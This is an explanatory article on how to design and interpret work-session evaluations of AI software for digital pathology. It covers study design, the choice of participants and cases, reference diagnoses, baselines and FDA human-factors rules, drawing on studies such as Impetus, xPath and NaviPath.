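# Evaluating AI tools for pathology through work sessions with pathologists

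## What a pathologist work session is and what it tests

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue and cells. When a surgeon removes a breast tumour, or a urologist takes needle samples from a prostate, a pathologist looks at thin slices of the tissue under magnification and decides whether they contain cancer and, if so, what kind and how aggressive it is. A growing number of hospitals scan those slices and read them on a screen, and companies and universities have written AI software that analyses the scans. One way to test such software is a work session, in which a practising pathologist reads real cases with the tool, usually for one to two hours, while researchers watch, record and ask questions. Understanding what the researchers see requires knowing what pathologists look at and how they read it without AI.

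### From tissue to whole-slide image

Tissue starts to break down once it loses its blood supply, so staff first put it in a formaldehyde solution, which cross-links its proteins and hardens it. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. A pathologist describes and measures the specimen and picks the pieces worth examining, because a whole lung or colon won't fit under a microscope. Technicians draw out the water with alcohol and xylene, soak the pieces in paraffin wax and cast them in a block. They cut the block into sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick with a microtome, a precision slicer, and mount the sections on glass. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so they stain it, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink, and then put a thin cover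 on top.

Fixing tissue alone can take a day or more. In the 2025 study *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, set at Bicêtre Hospital in France, biopsies spent at least six hours in fixative and surgical specimens spent 24 to 48 hours. Saving minutes at the screen therefore probably matters more for the pathologist's workload than for the patient's wait.

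Much of this is done by hand, so sections can fold, air bubbles can get under the cover, and colours vary between laboratories and batches. A pathologist can recognise a fold and ask for a fresh section, but software has to work with whatever image it receives.

A scanner then photographs the slide at 20 or 40 times magnification to produce a whole-slide image. A large image has more than 100,000 pixels on each side and takes up over 10 gigabytes. The file holds copies at several resolutions, so viewing software can zoom as an online map does, without loading everything at once. At full resolution, a monitor of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels shows about one part in 2,700 of such an image. Digitisation also changes how staff prepare slides. In the department that *Prior to Implementation of Digital Pathology* (2022) covers, staff had to put less tissue in each cassette and position sections more carefully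 on the glass.

### How a pathologist reads a slide

A pathologist reads the patient's history and the description of the specimen before examining the slide, because the same appearance can mean different diseases in different patients. Dammak and colleagues give the example of ulcerative colitis and a form of colitis that accompanies diverticula, small pouches in the bowel wall. The pathologist also checks that the slide shows the tissue it is supposed to show.

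The pathologist then looks at the overall architecture at low magnification, 2 or 4 times, including where a lesion ends, whether its edge is smooth or ragged, and which areas are dead or unusually crowded. At 20 or 40 times, the pathologist examines individual cells and their nuclei and looks for dividing cells. *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* (2010) describes the same two phases, a panoramic scan and then a closer examination of chosen areas, as a strategy that pathologists learn in training.

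For *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), Thai, Li and colleagues tracked the eyes, mouse and on-screen view of 11 pathologists at Ohio State University as they searched lymph nodes for spread from breast cancer. The 1,140 readings took 18.69 hours, or about a minute each, and the pathologists often zoomed in and out. The number of views varied widely. One pathologist located a 2.3 mm deposit in seven views. Another went through 175 views before correctly identifying a 0.8 mm deposit, then missed a 0.28 mm deposit on a different slide after 135 views.

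Accuracy depended heavily on tumour size. The pathologists got about 95% of slides right when the tumour was larger than 2 mm, and almost every healthy slide. For deposits between 0.2 and 2 mm, they got 41% right in the first experiment and 49% in the second. They had only H&E slides and could not return to an earlier one, so these numbers probably understate their accuracy in routine work. Even so, help with these smaller deposits would probably be worth having. Some misses can come from what Thai and colleagues call navigation errors, in which the reader never views the tumour at a magnification that would reveal it.

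A pathologist can call a lymph node positive after finding one convincing cluster of tumour cells, but has to search the whole node before calling it negative.

If the diagnosis is still uncertain after H&E, the pathologist orders further stains. The most specific is immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies attach to a chosen protein and a dye, often brown, shows where they are. The pathologist then combines the findings with the patient's history, writes a report and signs it. Phrases such as "consistent with" and "suggestive of" convey how certain the pathologist is, and the report may recommend more tests. One report can cover many slides. A prostate biopsy usually yields 12 to 18 thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, and takes between 20 minutes and more than an hour to report, according to Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive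 AI Tool*.

### What the AI puts in front of the reader

Most pathology software cuts a whole-slide image into small patches, analyses each one and reassembles the results. What the pathologist sees depends on how the developer presents those results.

Recommended regions are the simplest form of AI output. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Impetus, a research prototype that drew two yellow boxes on each slide to show pathologists where to start. The boxes surrounded the largest clusters of patches that looked unlike the rest. Impetus also offered two heatmaps, which covered the whole slide and needed interpretation. One coloured unusual or uncertain patches red, and the other was redder where the estimated probability of tumour was higher.

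Other tools return a number, such as a count of dividing cells or a score for how much of the tissue has taken up an antibody stain. Saraf and colleagues tested a prostate tool that also suggests a grade. It colours benign tissue green and the three Gleason patterns yellow, light blue and deep blue. The patterns describe how disordered the cancerous glands look, and the tool uses them to propose a Grade Group from 1 to 5, which strongly influences the choice of treatment.

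Some software goes further and fills in the answer. Impetus opened the diagnosis form with a diagnosis already entered when its model was moderately confident, and marked the slide as diagnosed when confidence was high. Language models can now draft captions and whole reports. *PathStream* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents the newest variant, a copilot that receives one frame per second of the pathologist's own navigation around the slide. It describes a view only when the view contains something new, and writes a diagnosis at the end.

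Few such tools have reached the market. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that ended in February 2026. The search found four tools that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised for whole-slide images, and the paper discusses at least nine with the European CE mark. The authorised tools it found do narrow jobs and leave the decision to a person.

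Developers can also choose when the output appears. Saraf and colleagues suggest that their software could run before the pathologist opens the slide, to highlight suspicious areas, or afterwards, to check for missed tumour. The timing might well change how the software affects the pathologist, even though the algorithm's accuracy would be the same.

### Why standalone performance cannot show clinical benefit

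The prostate study illustrates what a test without users can and cannot establish. Several of its authors work for Qritive, a Singapore company. To develop the AI, 27 pathologists annotated slides on Qritive's software platform. The team then ran the AI on 150 other slides, for which two specialists in urological pathology had agreed on a reference diagnosis. Eleven other pathologists read the same slides without AI, and their majority view counted as their answer. The AI flagged all 109 slides with cancer, and the majority found 107. On the 41 benign slides, the AI was right 38 times and the majority 39 times.

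That is a strong result for detection, but hospitals do not read biopsies by a majority vote of 11, and the vote does not show how far individual readers differed. Grading was less accurate. The AI matched the reference Grade Group in 57 of the 109 cancers, graded 47 too high and graded five too low. Two of the benign slides received the highest grade because the software mistook a tissue fold and a staining fault for aggressive tumour.

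No pathologist in the study read a slide with the AI's help. Saraf and colleagues state that their findings therefore could not show better accuracy, shorter reporting times, greater confidence or closer agreement between readers. For example, the study did not test whether a pathologist looking at the coloured overlay would have accepted the two small, low-grade cancers that the majority missed, or dismissed them as more false alarms.

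A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the chance that an assisted pathologist is right in those cases, and *b* the chance that the pathologist is right when the AI is wrong. Accuracy with the tool is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

A standalone test measures only *p*, which was 0.52 for exact grading in the prostate study. Suppose, for illustration, that pathologists always accept a correct grade, so that *a* is 1. With the same software, they would end up with about 90% of grades correct if they fixed 80% of the wrong ones, but only about 62% if they fixed 20%. To call either figure a benefit, one would still need to know how accurately the same pathologists grade without the software.

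The time figures have a similar problem. The AI took 45 seconds to a minute per slide, which Saraf and colleagues extrapolate to 12 to 18 minutes for a typical case. This covers only computing time, not the time to upload and load the images or the pathologist's work in checking the overlays. A pathologist might dismiss a false grade of 5 on a benign slide at a glance, or might need an extra stain and a second opinion.

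PathStream's evaluation has the same limit, though it is less obvious because the evaluation includes human behaviour. Liao and colleagues tested the copilot on 403 recordings of pathologists reading slides. It scored 77.87 out of 100 for agreement between its final diagnosis and the reference, against 62.76 for the strongest competing model. But the pathologists had made those recordings without a copilot, so its output could not lead them to go back to an area, stop early or switch it off. Such changes in behaviour would make it useful or harmful in practice.

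Standalone tests are still needed to filter out weak tools before a work session, since software that misses obvious cancers on stored slides isn't worth a pathologist's time. But technical success alone "does not establish clinical utility," as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) write in *High Time for Pathology AI*.

### The two questions of a work session

Gu and colleagues tested Impetus with eight pathologists at UCLA Health, from residents to senior staff, in what they called work sessions. Each participant diagnosed 16 slides in about an hour, 12 with Impetus and four with a plain slide viewer, and gave a short interview after each. The researchers wanted to know whether the AI "can be compatibly integrated into pathologists' workflow" and whether it adds value to their diagnosis. The model behind Impetus is long out of date, but both questions apply to every kind of output described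 above.

Workflow integration means how well a tool fits the order, timing and responsibilities of the existing reading routine. A recommended region might come before the low-magnification scan or replace it. A pre-filled diagnosis may leave it unclear who examined the slide. Added value means a measurable improvement over reading without the tool in accuracy, time, effort, consistency or the number of extra tests ordered.

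A tool can fit into pathologists' routine without improving their accuracy much. Software that reliably boxed tumours larger than 2 mm would fit easily but help very little, because the Ohio pathologists already got about 95% of those slides right. They struggled with small deposits, which Impetus was poor at finding. Conversely, an excellent detector of small deposits is of little use if its result arrives after the pathologist has signed the report.

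Work sessions are better for testing whether a tool fits a pathologist's work than whether it adds value. Within an hour, an observer can see whether the pathologist goes to the box first, ignores the heatmap or searches the whole slide regardless. Gu and colleagues drew their conclusions from observation and from themes in the interviews. This evidence shows what eight people at one hospital did with the tool and thought of it, but not whether their diagnoses improved.

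Yousef and colleagues rank the evidence for pathology AI by study type. Work sessions are not on their list, but they fit between its first two steps, standalone tests and reader studies. Standalone tests measure the algorithm's accuracy on stored slides. A work session shows how pathologists use the output, where it hinders them and whether a benefit looks plausible enough to measure. Reader studies, in which several pathologists diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without AI, can estimate the change in accuracy and reading time under controlled conditions. Silent deployment runs the software on a hospital's incoming cases but hides the output from staff, so it tests reliability and speed without affecting care. To measure effects on workload, clinical decisions and patients, a hospital has to let its pathologists use the tool on live cases and compare the results with practice without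 it.

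## Setting the question before the session

A work session of an hour or two covers only a few cases, so researchers have to decide in advance what they are looking for. A formative study, done during development to find problems and improve the tool, can help them decide. It can start before any software exists. Researchers watch pathologists diagnose real cases with their current equipment, then interview them about what is slow, difficult or unreliable.

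The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes watching people in their workplace, which shows how the work flows and where a device causes difficulty, and interviewing them, which brings out opinions and past problems. In pathology, interviews alone would probably miss a good deal, because experienced pathologists may find it hard to explain how they reach a diagnosis, as some told King, Williams and colleagues for *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* (2022).

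### How xPath's interviews became hypotheses

The UCLA group behind Impetus used both methods for its next prototype, xPath, which grades meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, recruited four senior pathologists from one medical centre who had 9 to 44 years of experience and examined meningiomas every week. Each visit took about an hour. The researchers explained the project, asked the pathologist to think aloud while examining a real whole-slide image, and then interviewed them for about 25 minutes.

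The pathologists described three difficulties. Grading takes a long time, because one tumour can fill eight to twelve H&E slides and the signs of aggressive growth may be tiny and rare. It is also subjective. Under World Health Organization guidelines, a tumour is grade 2 if it has 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten neighbouring high-power fields (each the area visible at 400 times magnification), but the guidelines do not specify which ten to count. Finally, less experienced pathologists struggle to keep track of several criteria at once. Gu and colleagues thought that ordinary software without AI could solve this last problem by storing annotations.

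The team drew three requirements from the interviews and saw each as a gap in existing tools. Comprehensiveness meant covering all the tests and criteria in the guidelines, where earlier tools had covered only parts of the task. Explainability meant showing the evidence for a suggested grade, including where on the slide the software had found each dividing cell. Integrability meant letting pathologists work much as they already did and overrule any result. Pathologists sometimes have a trainee do the searching and base their diagnosis on what the trainee finds, so the team designed the AI to do the trainee's job. xPath shows a suggested grade first, then the criterion that mainly determined it, then the individual regions.

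These requirements came from only four pathologists, all senior staff at one centre, whereas eight of the 12 people who later tested xPath were residents, who are still in training. The four also wanted the AI to be accurate and reproducible, but the team left this off the list because it expected good models to meet this need. In the team's own tests, the detector of dividing cells scored 0.755 on F1, a measure that combines missed cells and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Accuracy was therefore still an open question, and the team did make it the subject of its first prediction for the work sessions.

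There were six predictions in all, most of them comparing xPath with a plain slide viewer.

| Prediction | Measure | What would have contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Grades are as accurate as with the viewer | Share of grades that match the reference diagnosis | A lower share, though the team set no margin |
| Pathologists take less time | Logged time from opening the case to grading it | Equal or longer time |
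| Pathologists feel less effort | Ratings of both systems | Equal or worse ratings |
| xPath is more comprehensive | Ratings of both systems | Equal or lower ratings, which were very unlikely |
| xPath is more explainable | Ratings of xPath only | Nothing specified |
| xPath fits the routine better | Ratings of both systems | Equal or lower ratings |

Some of the predictions could have failed much more easily than others. The questionnaire defined a comprehensive system as one that provides detections for several criteria across the entire slide. A plain viewer detects nothing, so xPath was almost certain to be rated higher. The prediction about explainability had no clear way to fail, because the pathologists had no second system to rate and the team had set no minimum score. The prediction about time was much better because it could be checked by timing the pathologists. It turned out to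 be wrong, as they took longer with xPath. The prediction about routine could also have failed, but it relied on the pathologists' opinions, which can be favorable even when a tool disrupts their work.

### Choosing the tool's role

A team also has to decide how the AI will be used, because the same software can be used in several ways. As a first reader, it shows its output when the slide opens, and as a second reader, it does so only after the pathologist has finished. In triage, it sorts cases before anyone reads them, for example by setting aside those that look negative. It can also show its output only when the pathologist asks for help.

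King and colleagues explored these choices in interviews with 20 consultants (senior hospital doctors in Britain) and five trainees from five National Health Service organisations in the north of England. The interviews lasted 56 minutes on average. The researchers used a realist approach, a way of studying what works, for whom and in what circumstances. They first drew tentative theories from 101 publications, then asked the interviewees whether those theories matched their experience.

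One theory was that recommended regions would save time, because pathologists would need to look at less of each slide. The interviewees generally liked the idea, but some feared that pathologists would examine the rest of the slide less carefully. King and colleagues therefore revised the theory, proposing that the tool should act as a second reader and that the benefit should be accuracy rather than speed. In a session for such a tool, the team should look mainly for tumours that the pathologist finds only after seeing the AI's output. A team that measured only reading time could reject a useful tool.

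Many interviewees preferred to start the AI themselves. They doubted that an automatic tool would properly account for the patient's history or a badly stained slide. Yet most would let the AI run automatically for some tasks, such as counting cells or ordering extra stains before the pathologist opens the case. King and colleagues concluded that each pathologist needs settings for which help to receive and when, not just an off switch. If a session gives everyone the same fixed settings, a tool may seem a worse fit than it would be in practice.

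Triage raises the question of who is liable for a mistake. Pathologists whose names go on a report would very likely look at the case themselves, even if the AI had called it negative, and no time would be saved. Researchers could test this by counting how often pathologists reopen cases that the software has set aside. The interviewees were more willing to accept AI triage in national cancer programmes, where samples vary little and few results are possible. Generalists also worried that AI would take the simple cases and leave them with a day of difficult ones.

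A tool's usefulness also depends on the organ. Interviewees expected recommended regions to help little in breast and kidney pathology, where lesions often have clear edges, and more in prostate pathology, where the edges are often unclear. A team should therefore name the specialty in its question and be cautious about applying the answer to others.

The British interviews conflict with xPath's design in two places. Explainability was one of xPath's three requirements, but most of the interviewees did not mind if an AI could not explain itself, provided that someone had evaluated it properly. The task may account for much of this difference, since a pathologist who has to confirm a count of dividing cells needs to see which cells the software counted, and can do that without knowing how the model works. The second conflict, about order, is harder to explain. xPath starts with a suggested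 grade, while one British pathologist wanted to read the case "blind" and check the AI afterwards, and either order could be called a good fit with the routine. More interviews would not settle the matter, particularly as the British interviewees had never used AI, so a team should treat such preferences as predictions to test.

### Formative tests, summative tests and device rules

Most work sessions on prototypes are formative, even when researchers compare the tool with a baseline. A summative study comes at the end of development and tests whether the intended users can use the finished product safely and effectively. The FDA calls it human factors validation testing.

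In formative work, the FDA lets a company use a rough mock-up, recruit a few people, include its own employees and stop to discuss a problem. Summative testing requires the final interface, participants who represent the real users, and realistic conditions. Participants must work without interference, and the FDA does not accept think-aloud because it "does not reflect actual use behavior". Training should resemble what customers would receive, with a gap before the test so that participants can forget some of it. The xPath sessions, in which 12 people tried a research prototype after a guided walkthrough, would not qualify as summative testing.

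If a company skips formative work and then finds design flaws in its summative test, the FDA regards that test as formative. Good results from a prototype cannot replace a summative test, since the final interface may differ.

For either kind of study, a manufacturer first describes the intended users, their training and the place where they will work. It then lists the users' tasks and marks the critical ones, which are those that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if done wrongly or not at all. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and does or could cause harm. The result must also differ from what the user expected, and a fault in the device cannot be the only cause.

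In pathology, these definitions depend on the role the team has chosen for the tool. Suppose a tool boxes suspicious areas, and a pathologist looks only inside the boxes and misses a tumour elsewhere. If the manufacturer expects pathologists to search the whole slide, this is a use error on a critical task. If the instructions tell them to rely on the boxes, the pathologist has used the tool correctly, and the fault lies with the software or its intended use. Researchers can't score this behaviour until someone has written down what the pathologist is supposed to do.

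The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population in a summative test. This is a minimum for finding serious usability problems, not for measuring diagnostic accuracy. Populations are distinct if they do different tasks or have characteristics that would probably affect how they use the device. Residents and senior pathologists might well count as two populations, which would mean at least 30 participants.

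The FDA revised this guidance on 3 August 2026, for the first time since 2016. Research Collective, a human-factors firm, lists three main changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of a model report. It does not list a change to the minimum number of participants, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged.

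A companion guidance, in force since 1 August 2026, covers how much of this work a company should submit. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) gives the example of software that finds lesions in the digestive tract. If the company improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, users or instructions, the FDA wants only a short summary, with no new test data. That could leave a gap for pathology AI, because a new version might miss different tumours from the old one. Pathologists who had learned where the old version was weak might not notice the change, since the screen would look the same.

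The main international standard, IEC 62366-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers usability only "as it relates to safety" (IEC, 2020). Its current edition combines the 2015 text with a 2020 amendment. Manufacturers specify the intended use, identify possible use errors and hazards, describe the situations in which harm could arise, and choose which of these situations to include in the summative evaluation. The European Union has no fixed number of participants for this evaluation, according to Medical Device HQ's *How to perform the summative evaluation for medical devices (IEC 62366-1)*. Guidance on applying the standard to AI is still a committee draft, according to *Medical devices*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN.

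A tool could meet all these expectations and still be of little use. The FDA advises companies not to time tasks in summative tests unless speed matters clinically, so software that slowed every pathologist down might pass. A team that wants to know whether its tool fits the routine or adds value has to set its own criteria.

### Turning "does it fit the routine?" into a test

In *Assessing Digital Readiness in Diagnostic and Clinical Pathology*, Kalra and Johnston (2026) found no validated tool for judging whether a pathology department's workflow is ready for digital systems, so there is no standard checklist to use.

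An imaginary tool looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes and acts as a second reader. The pathologist searches the node, marks any tumour, presses a key to reveal the AI's boxes, checks them and records a diagnosis. Ten pathologists each read eight slides with the tool, for a total of 80 readings. On two of the slides, the AI misses a tumour that pathologists normally find without help. Workflow integration concerns order, timing and responsibilities, and each can become a question that an observer can answer.

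To check the order of work, the team asks whether pathologists finish their own search before they reveal the boxes. The viewing software logs how much of the node they have seen at 10 times magnification or more. The tool fails if, in more than eight of the 80 readings, they reveal the boxes before seeing 90% of the node. The team would have to base the 90% on how much the same pathologists examine with a plain viewer. If they normally examine only 70%, they would miss the threshold even without the tool.

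The timing question is how long pathologists take to check the boxes. The xPath pathologists kept their usual routine and also examined the AI's findings, and the same could happen here. The tool fails if the median time from the key press to the diagnosis exceeds 20 seconds. The Ohio pathologists took about a minute per lymph-node slide, so an extra 20 seconds would lengthen the reading by a third.

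For responsibility, the team asks whether pathologists keep a correct finding when the AI shows no box. The two slides with tumours that the AI missed give 20 chances to observe this. The tool fails if even one pathologist withdraws a correct tumour mark. This limit is much stricter than the other two because the error could leave a patient's cancer untreated.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, and pathologists who would use the tool should help to set them. The team should write them down before the first session, because afterwards it is easy to pick a measure that favours the tool. For example, xPath's users took longer but reported less effort, and a team without prior predictions could have mentioned only the effort. Gu and colleagues had made separate predictions about time and effort, so they had to report that the one about time had failed.

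It also helps to agree on how the team would respond to each failure. If pathologists open the boxes too early, the developers could hide the boxes until the pathologist has entered a provisional diagnosis. If checking takes too long, the developers could reduce the number of false boxes, though the tool might then miss more tumours. If a pathologist gives up a correct finding, the team should stop and redesign the tool before recruiting anyone else.

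## Choosing the participants, the cases and the comparison

A limit such as "no more than 20 seconds to check the AI's boxes" means little until the team has decided who does the checking, on which slides, and what the tool has to outperform. These choices can change the result even when the tool stays the same.

The UCLA group chose participants, cases and a comparison for each of three tools. After Impetus and xPath, it built NaviPath, which helps pathologists count dividing cells by pointing them to areas that contain many. Gu, Wang and colleagues tested NaviPath with 15 people in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023).

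| Tool | Participants | Experience | Medical centres | Read by each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impetus | 8, from residents to senior staff | 1 to 43 years | 1 | 16 slides |
| xPath | 12, including 8 residents | 2 to 10 years | 3, in one country | 2 to 5 small cases |
| NaviPath | 15, including 13 residents | 2 to 5 years | 5, in two countries | 2 slides |

### Who should take part

Residents are easier to recruit than specialists. For xPath, Gu and colleagues advertised by word of mouth and mailing lists, and they attributed their small sample to the limited availability of brain pathology specialists. *xPath*, an earlier version of the paper (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), mentions a $100 gift card for a session of about 70 minutes, an amount that probably appeals more to a resident than to a senior consultant.

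Residents are also a sensible choice if the tool is meant for them, and the interviews behind xPath suggested that they might gain the most. But a senior colleague normally checks a resident's diagnosis before it goes out, so residents can't tell a team much about whether a specialist would sign a report that relied on the tool.

An AI tool may have little room to improve specialists' accuracy. The evaluation of SMILY involved 12 pathologists who had finished their residency between one and 20 years earlier. SMILY is a research tool that searches for prostate images similar to the one a pathologist is examining. To keep the task from being too easy, the researchers chose images on which other pathologists had disagreed.

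A team that wants to learn about both junior and senior pathologists needs enough of each. *Deep Learning-Based Recognition of Cervical Squamous Interepithelial Lesions* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2023) included two pathologists with less than five years of experience and two with at least ten. With only two people in each group, one unusually careful junior could hide the effect of experience. I would rather see researchers running a small study pick one group and say so in the title than split four people between two.

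Recruiting from several centres brings in different habits. One xPath participant counted only cells that were unmistakably dividing and noted that other pathologists might use a different threshold. Colleagues who trained together may well use the same one, so a study at a single hospital, such as the Impetus study, could miss such differences. The number of centres can also overstate how varied the participants are. NaviPath's 15 participants came from five centres, but 11 of them worked at two. The only attending, a fully qualified senior doctor, was also the only participant from the fifth centre, so nobody could tell whether seniority or local habit explained what that person did.

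People who helped to design a tool are poor judges of it. One of the 12 people who tested xPath had also been one of the four interviewed to work out its requirements. A team that can't avoid this overlap should at least check whether the results hold without that person.

Participants' familiarity with digital slides affects the comparison because the baseline is usually a digital viewer. All 12 xPath participants had used digital slides, seven of them weekly, but mainly for training or to review remote cases. Many found it hard to navigate a slide on screen, which Gu and colleagues attributed partly to unfamiliarity with the viewer. A tool that takes people straight to the right area will look better when compared with a viewer they struggle to use.

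One solution is to recruit only experienced users. In *WHO/ISUP grading of clear cell renal cell carcinoma*, three consultants read slides at their usual workstations. All had used digital pathology for at least a year and needed no extra training. Results from such users apply to departments that already use digital pathology. If the tool is also meant for newcomers, the team can include them, give them time to practise with the plain viewer, and vary which system they start with. NaviPath's participants ranged from three who saw digital slides daily to one who had never seen any.

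### How many cases, and which ones

The number of cases that fit in an hour depends on the task. The Impetus team found in pilot sessions that 16 lymph-node slides would fit. NaviPath's participants read two slides, because assessing the dividing cells across a whole slide took them 10 to 13 minutes on average. They spent the remaining 40 minutes or so on a video tutorial, instructions and an interview.

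These numbers are far too small to represent a pathologist's normal work. According to *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline*, the College recommends using at least 60 cases, covering the range and complexity of routine practice, when a laboratory checks that digital slides can replace glass for one use. The review found that 68% of the studies it examined in cytology, the examination of loose cells, used fewer than 60 cases, and one used five. An xPath case took about six minutes with the plain viewer, so 60 cases would take about six hours.

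With so few cases, a team usually has to include a higher proportion of serious disease than a pathologist would normally see. xPath's six test cases included two of each grade, although most meningiomas in practice are grade 1. A random sample of six might easily have contained no grade 3 tumour, and the team would have learned nothing about the patients for whom a missed sign matters most.

People search differently when they expect to find something, so enriching the sample with disease may make pathologists more alert than they are in routine work, where most slides are benign. Gu and colleagues cite research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and use it to explain why NaviPath's participants overlooked so many dividing cells without AI. An enriched sample also has fewer benign cases on which the AI could raise a false alarm. The team should include some benign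 or low-grade cases and avoid telling participants how many there are of each kind.

Case difficulty raises a similar problem, because pathologists will get easy cases right with or without the tool. SMILY's team chose two images on the border between cancer grades, two in which an irrelevant feature took up more space than the important one, and two with a mixture of patterns. Such cases show whether a tool helps a pathologist think through a difficult decision, but they provide little evidence of its effect on a normal day's work. The "correct" answer is also least certain for these cases.

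### xPath's virtual cases

A real meningioma case takes a resident of average experience about an hour, so one case would have filled the whole xPath session. Gu and colleagues therefore created smaller cases using what they called a "virtual cookie cut". They started with 18 scanned slides, 11 stained with H&E and seven with Ki-67, an antibody stain that marks cells that are multiplying. They cut squares of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels from the H&E slides, along with the matching area of the Ki-67 slide where one was available. Two H&E squares made up one virtual patient.

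At the scanner's resolution, each square covered about 7.5 mm of tissue on each side. Together, the two squares had less than a fifth as many pixels as one large slide, though part of such a slide is blank glass. The team made nine virtual patients and used three for the tutorial and six for the test.

The tissue and the signs of disease were real, which is the main advantage over a made-up exercise. Pathologists still had to zoom in, find dividing cells and weigh several criteria. But an expert had chosen every square because it contained areas that were decisive for the diagnosis. In real work, a pathologist first has to search ten or more slides for those areas, and much of what they look at is irrelevant. AI help would arguably be most valuable for this search, but cutting out the squares in advance removed most of it.

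The virtual cases also left out some decisions. Participants knew that every case was a meningioma, so they only had to grade it, and they couldn't order another stain. xPath suggested areas with small cells, one of the grading criteria, but participants found it hard to tell these from inflammation without further stains, so the team had to give up testing that feature.

It's unclear whether the small cases helped or hurt xPath, because on a full set of slides the AI would save more searching but also produce more findings to check. Multiplying the time per virtual case is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the time for a real one. Having a few participants each read one complete case in a separate session would be a better check.

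### Who sets the reference diagnosis

The team needs a reference diagnosis for each case to score the readings. One neuropathologist provided the reference grades for xPath. Relying on one person is quick, but grading is subjective, so a participant who disagreed with the reference on a borderline case could have been right.

A neuropathologist also helped label the images used to train xPath's models. If the same person did both jobs, the AI may have learned that person's habits, and pathologists who followed it would have scored well for agreeing with one colleague. The training and test slides also came from the same hospital, so the AI was tested on material similar to its training data. Ideally, two or more specialists who had no part in the training would grade each case separately, and another specialist would settle disagreements.

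An and colleagues tested participants on precancerous changes of the cervix, using the diagnoses in the hospital's original pathology reports as the reference. Such diagnoses come from real patient care, but they may rest on information that participants don't have. In this study, they were based on two antibody stains, p16 and Ki-67, as well as H&E. Participants had only the scanned slides in the round without AI, while in the other round they also saw where the AI predicted that p16 would be positive. A fairer comparison would have given them the actual p16 stain in both rounds, because pathologists can order it in practice.

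NaviPath's team used a public collection of dog breast tumours in which the dividing cells were already labelled. This spared them the tedious work of marking every dividing cell on a slide and let them score individual cells instead of a single diagnosis per slide. However, the 15 participants were doctors who treat people. Dividing cells look much alike in dogs and humans, so the mismatch may not matter for counting them, but dog tumours would be a poor basis for judging how the tool fits into the diagnosis of a human patient.

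### What to compare the tool with

The usual baseline is a plain digital viewer, because it's cheap, it works over the internet, and researchers can record what participants do in both conditions. The xPath and Impetus studies used ASAP, a free viewer, while NaviPath's team built its own, with zooming and a small overview map.

A new tool differs from a plain viewer in more than its AI. xPath also gave pathologists an organised list of grading criteria, which may partly explain any gain in their accuracy. A viewer with the same list but no AI would have been a better baseline for measuring what the AI added.

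SMILY was compared with a simpler AI interface that showed a ranked list of similar images, as older search tools did. SMILY also let pathologists refine the search, for example by choosing an area or moving a slider. This comparison tests whether the refinement controls help, but not whether either version is better than having no AI. It is therefore more useful to developers choosing between interfaces than to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

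For many hospitals, the alternative to an AI tool is a microscope. Seven of xPath's 12 participants said they preferred a microscope and glass slides to a digital interface, and one called the microscope much faster. Gu and colleagues didn't include a microscope in their comparison because the sessions took place online during the pandemic. Their participants took longer with xPath than with the viewer, so the gap could be wider against a microscope. Virtual cases would also have been difficult to reproduce on glass slides, which can't be cropped with software.

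Adding a microscope to the comparison takes time. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, four qualified pathologists and four residents each attended four sessions at least two weeks apart, two with a microscope and two on screen. The study lasted about a year. That much work is hard to justify for a prototype that may change within a month. A department that already reads on screen can do without the microscope, but one that still uses glass slides needs this comparison before it buys scanners and AI together.

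The AI on its own is a useful extra baseline and takes up none of the participants' time. NaviPath's team compared pathologists using the tool with the AI alone, to see whether the pathologists added anything. But the team counted the AI's results only in the areas each participant had visited, so the AI's score depended partly on where that participant chose to look.

### Order, names and memory

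People get faster as they learn a task and slower as they tire. If everyone used the AI second, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the tool and how much from practice or fatigue. The UCLA studies used counterbalancing, so that some participants started with the AI and others with the viewer.

The researchers also gave the systems neutral names, such as "system 1" and "system 2", to avoid hinting at which one they hoped would win. This is easy to do but probably hides very little, because only one of the screens shows AI findings. SMILY's team used "Version A" and "Version B" and varied which system got which name, so that any preference for the letter A would cancel out.

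If participants read the same slides with both systems, each pathologist acts as their own comparison and neither system gets the easier slides. But participants may remember the cases, and memory could affect more than accuracy. *Do Physicians Remember Cases?* (Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, 2023) tested whether residents who had seen a breast biopsy before would also read it faster, feel more confident and find it less difficult. Each of these effects would favour whichever system came second.

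Studies usually leave a washout period between readings of the same case, but there is little agreement on how long it should be. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of studies comparing microscopes with screens, found gaps from a few days to many months. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* used just over two weeks, in line with the College's guidance, and rotated the images to a different angle for each reading. In radiology, *Bringing light to the reading room* (2026) used a gap of more than six months.

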